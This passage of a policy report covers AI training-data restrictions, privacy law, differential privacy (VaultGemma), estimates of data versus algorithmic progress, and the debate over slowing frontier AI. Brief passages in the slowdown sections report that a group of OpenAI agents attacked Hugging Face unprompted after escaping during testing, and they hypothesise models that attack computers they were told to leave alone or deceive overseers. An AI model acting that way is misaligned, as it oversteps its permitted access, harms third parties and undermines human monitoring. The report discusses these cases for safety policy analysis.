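| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus performs about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released a year earlier. The larger one matches Llama 3.1 70B on language understanding but trails it by 10.7 points on MMLU. It also trails OLMo 2 32B, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

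The opt-outs may have contributed to this gap, since larger models absorb more of the rare facts that a missing site might have supplied. But Apertus differs from its competitors in many other ways. About 40% of its pretraining text was not in English. The team also used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the learning signal so that the model cannot memorise long passages. After post-training, Apertus was weak at mathematics and coding, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most competitors had gone through extra reinforcement learning that Apertus had not. They did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered corpus, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to compliance.

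Apertus was also well behind the frontier when it came out. Its larger model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Apertus shows that a publicly funded team can respect opt-outs and still produce a useful model, but a company trying to lead the world in AI might find the text it left out more valuable.

### Openly licensed text

A stricter approach is to use only text whose owners have given everyone permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, government documents and books old enough to be in the public domain. The team accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which excludes those that forbid commercial use.

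Two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, were trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens from an openly licensed collection. They were about as good as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of compute and a lot of unlicensed text. Comma tended to do better on academic knowledge and code and worse on common sense, probably because the collection is full of papers and documentation but has relatively few of the blogs and hobby sites where people describe ordinary life.

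Comma shows that developers have better alternatives to unrestricted scraping than century-old books. It does not refute OpenAI's claim to the House of Lords, because most openly licensed text is still under copyright and Llama 2 was no longer close to the frontier by 2025.

Quantity is a more serious problem here than with opt-outs. At roughly four bytes per token, the 8 terabytes of openly licensed text is around 2 trillion tokens before filtering, and the longer Comma run had to repeat some sources many times. A compute-optimal model at Grok 4's scale would need about 41 trillion tokens. A rule that limited developers to openly licensed text would leave them about 95% short of that, whereas the opt-outs of January 2025 removed 8%.

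A page can also be openly licensed even though its site opts out of crawling. The sites Fan and colleagues removed include Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and BioMed Central, a publisher of medical journals. Both publish most of their content under open licences, and the Common Pile contains Stack Exchange posts and openly licensed biomedical papers from a public archive. A developer that obeys robots.txt may therefore be able to get many of the missing medical papers lawfully elsewhere, which would shrink the one specialist loss the Swiss experiments found.

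### Copyright filters are not privacy filters

None of these experiments tests the effect of a strict privacy law. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers in most of its data, but left in people's names and the rest of what others had written about them. Texts were selected for the Common Pile by licence, and openly licensed texts can be full of personal data. Patents name their inventors, for example, and parliamentary records name everyone who spoke.

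If the woman on the patients' forum in Lyon had released her post under an open licence, it would qualify for a collection like the Common Pile even though it names her doctor. Conversely, a forum about gardening tools could block every AI crawler to protect its advertising income.

If a newspaper opts out, a developer can still get the same facts from a blog that repeats them. But a developer that has to remove someone's data under the GDPR can't just take it from another site, because the law covers information about a person wherever it appears. The repetition of facts across sites, which kept the Swiss team's losses small, would therefore help much less under this kind of privacy rule.

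However, developers can often comply with a privacy rule by deleting the names on a page and keeping the rest. Removing every page that identifies a living person would take out most journalism and much of Wikipedia, and would surely hurt models more than the opt-outs. Replacing the personal details would probably do much less damage. An experiment like the one by Fan and colleagues could measure both effects by training one model on each version of the corpus.

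### Differential privacy

Instead of removing personal data, a developer can limit how much the model learns from any single piece of text. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Imagine two training runs that are identical except that one includes a particular passage and the other doesn't. If training is differentially private, the two runs are likely to produce such similar models that nobody can confidently tell from the result whether the passage was there. Formally, for any set S of possible models:

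P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D and D′ are the two datasets, which differ by one passage, and M is the randomized training procedure. The number ε limits how much the passage can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

Training normally proceeds in steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of passages, works out how each one would adjust the model's parameters, and applies the average adjustment. The private version makes two changes:

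1. It caps the size of each passage's adjustment, so that an unusual passage cannot have an outsized influence.
2. It adds random noise to the total, enough to hide whether any one passage contributed.

The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn. Larger batches help because the useful signal grows while the noise stays the same size, so doubling the batch halves the noise in the average adjustment. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best choice under these conditions is a much smaller model than in ordinary training, with much larger batches. Relaxing the privacy guarantee brings little benefit unless the developer also adds compute or data.

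Google used these results to build VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of 2, so including a passage in the training data can make any given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. When Google's researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from its training data, they detected no memorisation.

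VaultGemma performed much worse than Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It answered about 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 answered about 40%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, VaultGemma scored about 39% and Gemma 3 about 62%. Google compared VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. The loss in performance is far larger than in any of the opt-out experiments, although better methods and more compute could reduce it.

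The guarantee also applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. VaultGemma would learn almost nothing about the woman in Lyon from a single post describing her illness, but it could learn her story if a hundred websites repeated it. The developer also has to collect and process her post before adding any noise, so it still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

VaultGemma's scores indicate how much performance models might lose, with current techniques, under a rule much stricter than existing privacy laws. They are a poor guide to the GDPR's effect, because no major privacy law requires developers to pretrain with differential privacy. Developers can avoid much of the loss by pretraining normally on public text and using differential privacy only when they later train on sensitive records, such as users' conversations.

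## How much of AI progress has come from data, and from which kinds?

The experiments with opted-out and openly licensed text measure what a model loses at a single point in time. A restriction's effect on progress from year to year depends on how much of that progress comes from data, and on whether developers had to collect more data or only use what they had better. In small models, better data has contributed more than better model design since 2019, mostly because developers selected web text more carefully. Recent gains in frontier models seem to come more from data that developers buy or generate, little of which is covered by privacy law.

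### Compute multipliers

A model can improve because its developer used more compute, a better design or training method, or better data. To compare these, researchers use a compute multiplier, which is the factor by which an improved method or dataset reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a model takes 12 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a certain score with an old dataset and 10^18 FLOP with a new one, the new dataset has a multiplier of 12.

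The effects of compute and data are hard to separate completely because developers with more compute usually also train on more text. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a statistical analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, in which scale alone explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Some of that effect presumably comes from the extra text used in larger training runs.

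### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

The most direct attempt to separate the effects of data and model design is an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered selection from the web). They trained models using different combinations of recipe and corpus with up to 10^19 FLOP, trying several model sizes at each compute budget to find the best one. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

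At the largest budget, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a gain of 12.0 times, and improvements in model recipes gave 3.7 times. Patel and Han found that using the newest recipe and the newest corpus together gave a gain of only 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. This is less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, so the two kinds of improvement evidently overlap. If a developer switches to the new corpus first, it gains a factor of 12, and the new recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25. If it switches to the new recipe first, it gains a factor of 3.7, and the new corpus adds a factor of about 4. Data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more in the second.

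These models are tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters, and Grok 4 took roughly 50 million times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. Small runs also can't benefit from the many advances in model design since 2019 that make very large training runs stable or affordable.

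The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, code, legal opinions and patents, scored much worse than OpenWebText, although it is newer and far larger. Most of the test questions are about everyday English and general knowledge, so this score is weak evidence about the value of medical papers to a model that answers medical questions.

Some evidence from larger models also suggests that the choice of corpus matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares models with 8 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on a trillion tokens each. Each run used about 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. The models' average scores on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, depending on which selection of web text Nvidia used. This difference was larger than the gain from the new design component the paper proposes. Even these runs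 each used only about a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

### Why other estimates give more credit to methods

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed estimates of software progress, which includes both better methods and better data. His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold per year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He doubts that new model designs alone could explain this, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, yet the estimate implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between them. Ho thinks better data explains part of the gain and that some methods become more valuable as developers use more compute.

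In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied how compute affects the value of new methods. They trained small models with and without various improvements to see which could explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most helped only slightly. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

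A single invention whose advantage grows with scale can look like steady progress as developers scale up. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla advice to train on more text relative to model size. But their largest models had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

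Gundlach and colleagues' results do not contradict Patel and Han's, which are about test scores. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they measured how well models predict text. A model trained on textbooks may become much better at exam questions without becoming better at predicting ordinary web pages.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people called algorithmic progress came from better data. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better, which he attributes to training data that closely matches the skills people test. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. Qwen3 was also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. He proposed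 training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, which is essentially what Patel and Han did later.

In a discussion of Beren Millidge's post on the forum LessWrong, some readers cited the MIT results as evidence that methods had mattered more. A co-author of the MIT paper replied that it supported neither side, because it measured prediction and left out many improvements that make models more useful. In his view, researchers have made many changes with specific effects, which are hard to measure in a single unit.

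Some progress cannot be divided between data and methods because it required both. A reader of Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, pointed out that data for reinforcement learning would have been useless before developers invented a way to train on it. The method would also have been useless without the data.

Byrnes tried to explain why training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training a model with similar test scores cost only $73 in 2026. He divided the roughly 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient engineering, and 8 from better data. These are guesses by someone who has never trained a language model, but they again attribute more of the reduction to data than to learning methods.

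| Work | Period | How it measures performance | Gain from data | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy tests | 12.0 times | 3.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | Not tested | 3,360 times, mostly extrapolated |
| Byrnes | 2019–2026 | Tests of knowledge and reasoning | 8 times, a guess | 5 times, plus 2.5 from engineering, both guesses |

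### Selecting text and collecting it

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain comes mainly from better ways of extracting, cleaning and choosing pages, not from new kinds of text. A developer that could no longer crawl certain sites could still use these techniques on the remaining pages, but it couldn't keep finding better pages in the same archive forever.

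Filtering also becomes less useful as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this with models that learn from captioned images. With little compute, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data gave the best results. With 20 times as much compute, keeping 40% worked better, because training on the smaller selection repeated the same examples too many times.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found the same pattern in language models. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Filtering helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, provided they trained for long enough. Large models even learned something from pages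 with their words shuffled, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and one of the filters. They project that at about 10^30 FLOP, training on the whole of a 240-trillion-token crawl could become better than training on a filtered version. That much compute is 2,000 times what Grok 4 used, or nearly five years of growth at the current rate. The projection extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most 10 billion unique tokens. If it holds, future developers with much more compute might want many of the pages that are now discarded, so a restriction on data collection that has little effect on progress now could slow it more later.

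There is less evidence on the value of new kinds of text. One of Byrnes's readers noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 but matched them on a test of everyday situations. Byrnes suggested that books might explain this, since Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much book text as the open models' did. Gopher's corpus also had far more news, and DeepMind may have trained the model more skilfully, so the comparison is only weak evidence that access to particular sources matters.

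### The data that developers pay for

Patel and Han's experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement in AI, as well as expert demonstrations and synthetic data. Developers clearly think such data is worth a lot of money. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Some guess that generating data uses around 20% of the companies' compute, which would add billions more. According to Ho, Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in August 2025, and its rival Scale AI probably had similar revenue. These figures are all second-hand.

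Part of the money goes to RL environments. Millidge describes copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, in which a model can practise buying shoes or booking a flat. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the start-up Mechanize has one engineer spend about a week on each environment, which targets one weakness observed in a frontier model. A shortage of experts can limit production more than a shortage of money. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier developers, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists who can test models against malicious instructions is limited. If developers try to go too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop".

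Expert demonstrations provide another kind of data that is scarce on the web, which has plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of how a banker built one. OpenAI's Project Mercury has reportedly paid former investment bankers to create financial models as training examples. An AI model can learn from the steps as well as the result, and the people who write the examples know which mistakes matter.

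Synthetic data works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems, attempt each one, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Rewriting human text can also help. *Physics of Language Models* describes experiments in which a model often couldn't answer questions about a fact even after seeing the same passage 100 times, but learned to when the wording varied. Still, training only on synthetic data often works less well than including some human text.

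Developers can also train a smaller model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation is better for catching up with the frontier than for advancing it, because somebody has to build the better model first. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models without permission.

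User conversations show developers what people want and where models fail, but none of the estimates above measures how much they help. Business customers are often unwilling to share theirs. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an AI company trying to win such customers does best by promising never to train on their data.

Recordings of people at work could teach models the steps of jobs that leave few written records. For example, a developer could record an accountant's screen for a month, including any mistakes. But Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. They may become valuable, but there is little evidence that they have driven progress so far.

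### What privacy law covers

Privacy law does not affect most RL environments or most synthetic mathematics and code. It seldom restricts expert demonstrations either, because the developer can tell the experts how it will use their work and put those terms in a contract. Trade-secret law and contracts with former employers are a bigger problem, because they require a former banker, for example, to keep the old employer's information confidential.

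A developer can more easily comply with the GDPR when it trains on user conversations than when it trains on scraped text, because it can inform its users and let them opt out. It can't do the same for the people those users mention. If the woman in Lyon mentions her doctor while asking a chatbot about her illness, she can turn off training, but her doctor doesn't know the conversation exists.

Workplace recordings are likely to face the most serious difficulties. A nurse's screen shows patients' records, and a bank clerk's shows customers' accounts. The patients and customers gave their details for treatment or a loan, so using those details to train AI raises the problem of purpose limitation and requires a legal basis. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so asking them for consent is not a simple solution. It is much easier to record a programmer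 working on invented test data.

Privacy law has little effect on the data behind recent progress in mathematics and programming, but much more on data that could help AI learn jobs involving patients, customers and colleagues. Whether this affects frontier AI depends on how much of that data future models will need.

### Would a lack of data hold back AI that does AI research?

In September 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this question for a possible "software intelligence explosion". In such an explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and each generation would quickly build a better one, without many more chips. The author expects a lack of data to slow this process but not to stop it from accelerating.

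The author distinguishes three kinds of data bottleneck. A developer can lack quantity (more data like the data it already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills), or coverage (data on skills its current data doesn't cover at all). The author thinks all three could delay the automation of AI research. For example, programming data is abundant, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment to run.

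Once AI systems can do the research, the author doesn't expect the amount of data to be a major problem. Better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same dataset in many experiments. It is harder to get data that covers new methods. AI systems know today's methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote, but nobody will have written about the methods AI systems invent. The systems may therefore be worse at using their own methods than human ones until they produce enough examples or learn more efficiently.

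Data quality becomes a problem when models surpass the best human experts. Until then, developers can improve data by hiring better experts or choosing better text. After that, AI systems have to create better examples than anyone has produced. The author thinks this will be slower but possible, since reinforcement learning can already produce superhuman performance.

The claim that progress would still accelerate assumes that a data shortage would lengthen each stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months with no shortage. If the shortage makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But if it didn't delay the first, doubled the length of the second and quadrupled the third, they would all take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. The reason given for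 expecting a constant proportion is that every new method starts without a body of human writing. That is plausible for methods that AI can test quickly in software, but less convincing if each generation's work is harder to check than the last.

A shortage of compute could stop the explosion even if a shortage of data did not. The usual test, as Ho explains it, uses a number r, defined so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress can accelerate if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's analysis accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve r, for example from 1.6 to 0.8, and could plausibly prevent the explosion.

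Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* provides some support for this worry. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, it estimates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, instead of every seven. Patel and Han's results also make simple extrapolation risky. If better selection of web text produced much of the past gain, AI systems doing research can't count on repeating it. But as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out, they could test new selections far faster than people can.

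The forecast for other jobs depends heavily on a learning method that doesn't exist yet. Current models need far more examples than people do. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more. Forethought's author expects AI researchers to close this gap during the explosion, and to automate most work in competitive industries within a year afterwards. Human brains show that such efficient learning is possible, but this doesn't mean AI systems would discover it quickly. The author also admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models (how few examples they need in training) has improved so far.

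The author argues that a good learning method would work in many fields even if a model trained in one of them did not work in the others. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, although a network that has learned only chess plays Go badly. But both games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Nursing has none of these, so success in games is weak evidence that a method would work there.

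Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that for many tasks the problem is missing data, not models' inefficient use of it. People have written a great deal about negotiation, but there is no large collection of negotiations that records every decision and its result. He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because the AI systems that build them could not identify success. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on one popular test.

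Reed's objection is strongest for jobs outside AI companies. Forethought's conclusion is more believable inside them, because AI systems there can watch researchers work, run experiments and see what succeeds. But Reed told Transformer that AI research also depends on unwritten skills, such as running huge data centres and producing chips, and he expects the delays to add up to several years. Forethought's author would be surprised if data problems even doubled the length of the software explosion. Neither has a measurement that settles the disagreement, and both accept that AI would need some real data to learn most jobs.

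The amount of data AI needs to learn a job would also determine how much privacy law matters. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their work for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per occupation. If AI could learn a job from that, a developer could pay volunteers, explain what it would do with the recordings, and hide the names of patients and customers. Companies might still refuse to let their staff take part, to protect knowledge that gives them an advantage. But if AI still needed millions of examples of each task, developers would have to use records that hospitals, banks and insurers already hold, about people who never agreed to that use.

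## Would slower capability gains make AI safer?

Slowing the development of the most advanced models would make a catastrophe less likely only if people used the extra time to make AI safer. They would probably use some of it for safety work, and safety researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of a few years ago. But a slowdown that affects only careful developers could do harm, and nobody has slowed development at the frontier for long enough to measure the effect.

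### What the time is for

Much of the work of making AI safe takes time. Researchers have to find out why a model misbehaves, change its training and check that the change worked. Testers need weeks with a model to learn what it can do. Companies have to repair software that AI can now break into. Legislatures take even longer to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

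How dangerous a model is also depends on how much of this work people finish before the model is built. If capability rises more slowly, they can finish more of it before each new level, so each level should be less dangerous when it arrives.

Suppose the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, and a slowdown stretches this to eight. A team that needs two months to examine a model thoroughly could carry out four examinations per doubling instead of two. If a law takes two years to pass, the tasks models can complete would become 8 times as long in the meantime instead of 64 times. But some safety work advances only when models improve. If each doubling allows AI to detect one more kind of software flaw, developers gain one more kind per doubling at either pace. If work limited by time and work limited by model capability contributed equally at the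 faster pace, the slowdown would increase safety progress per doubling by half.

The benefit also depends on how well the work reduces risk. Suppose each doubling would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe if nobody did any safety work, and each month of work removes a fixed share of the risk that remains:

| Share of remaining risk removed per month | Risk over five doublings, four months each | Risk over five doublings, eight months each |
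|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 21% |

With these invented numbers, doubling the time removes a third of the risk if safety research is productive, but very little if it is nearly useless. Two people who are equally worried about AI can therefore disagree about slowing it down because they disagree about how productive safety research is.

In this calculation, danger comes with each new level of capability, but some dangers instead grow with the time spent at a level. Criminals who can use a model to write malicious software will do more damage in eight months than in four, unless defences improve.

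### Who wants to slow down, and by how much

When Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), few of the people who worried about extinction from AI wanted to discuss slowing it down. She complained that they dismissed the idea as too ambitious while trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness. She tentatively held that "probably" was a sensible first guess and that the idea deserved serious thought. She also disputed the claim that valuable technologies are unstoppable, citing human cloning, genetic engineering and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The vaccine example supports her argument, but it also shows how much harm excessive caution can do.

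The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made a more detailed case in his 2026 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He assumes that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and argues that people who accept that survival might require more time but reject any slowdown are in effect planning to die if it does. He most wants governments and companies to be able to slow down if the evidence gets worse. But he thinks the harms of slowing down could outweigh the benefits, even if a good deal of risk remains.

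In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought many opponents would ignore that distinction. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to slow down so that society has time to "harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

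By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his uses for that time: running the company's systems more carefully, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing.

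The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wants a much longer delay. Its July 2026 plan, described in Axios' *First look*, is to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The United States and China would agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, and AI companies would disclose nearly everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly, to keep any one of them from gaining too much power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence would cause.

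Some politicians want a permanent ban. When Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, Congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law against superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In his essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are enormous, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

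Company leaders know more about their models than outsiders do, but they have money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was already ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. This does not refute Amodei's argument, but Amodei's estimate of what a year or two would achieve is the judgement of someone with a financial interest.

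### Three kinds of slowdown

These proposals differ in what they would slow as well as by how much. A general slowdown reduces the rate of all AI progress, whether or not current models are dangerous. A fall in funding or a shortage of data or chips would cause one, and regulation can cause one by accident. Grace suspected that European data rules and ethics reviews accounted for more than half of the effort of one of her surveys, though she admitted that she may have misunderstood the rules. A general slowdown requires no agreement about which models are dangerous, but it delays medicines and useful software. Some of the extra time comes early, when safety researchers may have less to learn from the models.

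Developers could save a pause for a dangerous stage, continuing until a model reaches a set threshold and then stopping until they can show that their safeguards are good enough. Carlsmith prefers repeating this at every new level of capability, because he doubts that anyone will solve alignment permanently during a single long pause. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise as safety techniques improve.

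Such a pause requires a good test of when to stop. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is hard to game by training a model for a particular test. But RL can teach a model to break into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss this new ability. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model, which is more closely tied to the danger but harder to quantify.

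The third option is to slow only the dangerous capabilities. Grace's definition of slowing down includes moving money and researchers from risky projects to safer ones. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build powerful tools instead of AI that is at once general, autonomous and highly capable. He likes the aim but expects the proposal to lose more of AI's benefits than its supporters hope. The same programming skill can repair a hospital's software or attack it, and an AI system that needs a person's approval for every step will often be less useful.

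Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe to use internally. If a company built a new generation every four months and had to stop all work on the next one during the wait, 60 days would lengthen the cycle by half and 90 days by three quarters. The actual effect would be smaller, because its staff and older models could keep working.

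Elon Musk suggested that research would probably not slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would delay products without slowing capability gains. It would make the newest models harder for criminals to misuse and give software companies time to fix flaws. But it would offer little protection against a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face.

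### Does safety research need better models?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need to test their ideas on capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI system to study and spent much of their time on theory and toy experiments. In her view, a pause would force them back towards working this way.

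Amodei largely agrees about the past. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are different, because they misbehave in ways researchers can examine.

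Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a slowdown that comes too early. It is weaker once a useful model exists, because finding out how that model works still takes time. A team might need six months to discover why a model attacks computers it was told to leave alone. It would finish before capability doubled again if doubling took eight months, but not if it took four. Even with the extra time, the team couldn't study a kind of deception that appears only in the next generation of models.

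AI systems could also do safety research. Carlsmith considers this one of the best hopes for alignment, since human researchers are scarce and slow. But he points out that AI systems need time for this work too. A thousand of them can do twice as much in eight months as in four if the developer gives them the same computing power throughout. Slowing AI progress by taking away computing power could lose this benefit, so Carlsmith wants any slowdown agreement to leave enough computing power for alignment research.

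Supporters of faster progress can reply that the next generation of models might do in one month safety work that now takes eight. If so, developers would finish the safety work soonest by building those models first. But this plan requires developers to trust the new models, and making them trustworthy is part of the safety work. The models' results may also be convincing but wrong, and people would need time to check them. The argument for going faster is strongest for work that is easy to check, such as finding a flaw in a program, and weakest for predicting whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody can safely test.

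According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people are currently intelligent enough to solve alignment. They would use a long halt to create more capable researchers first, through biology or brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Carlsmith expects the biological route to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks an international agreement is likely to last. He also disagrees that safety researchers should abandon alignment work to campaign for a ban, because technical work could help whether or not governments manage to slow AI.

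### Overhang

A slowdown can also create an overhang, a stock of unused inputs that allows capability to jump when the restraint ends. If developers stop training larger models but chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first developer to resume can use everything that has accumulated. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a two-year pause would allow a training run 25 times as large as the last one before the pause. Belrose feared that such a jump would leave too little time to notice and correct mistakes.

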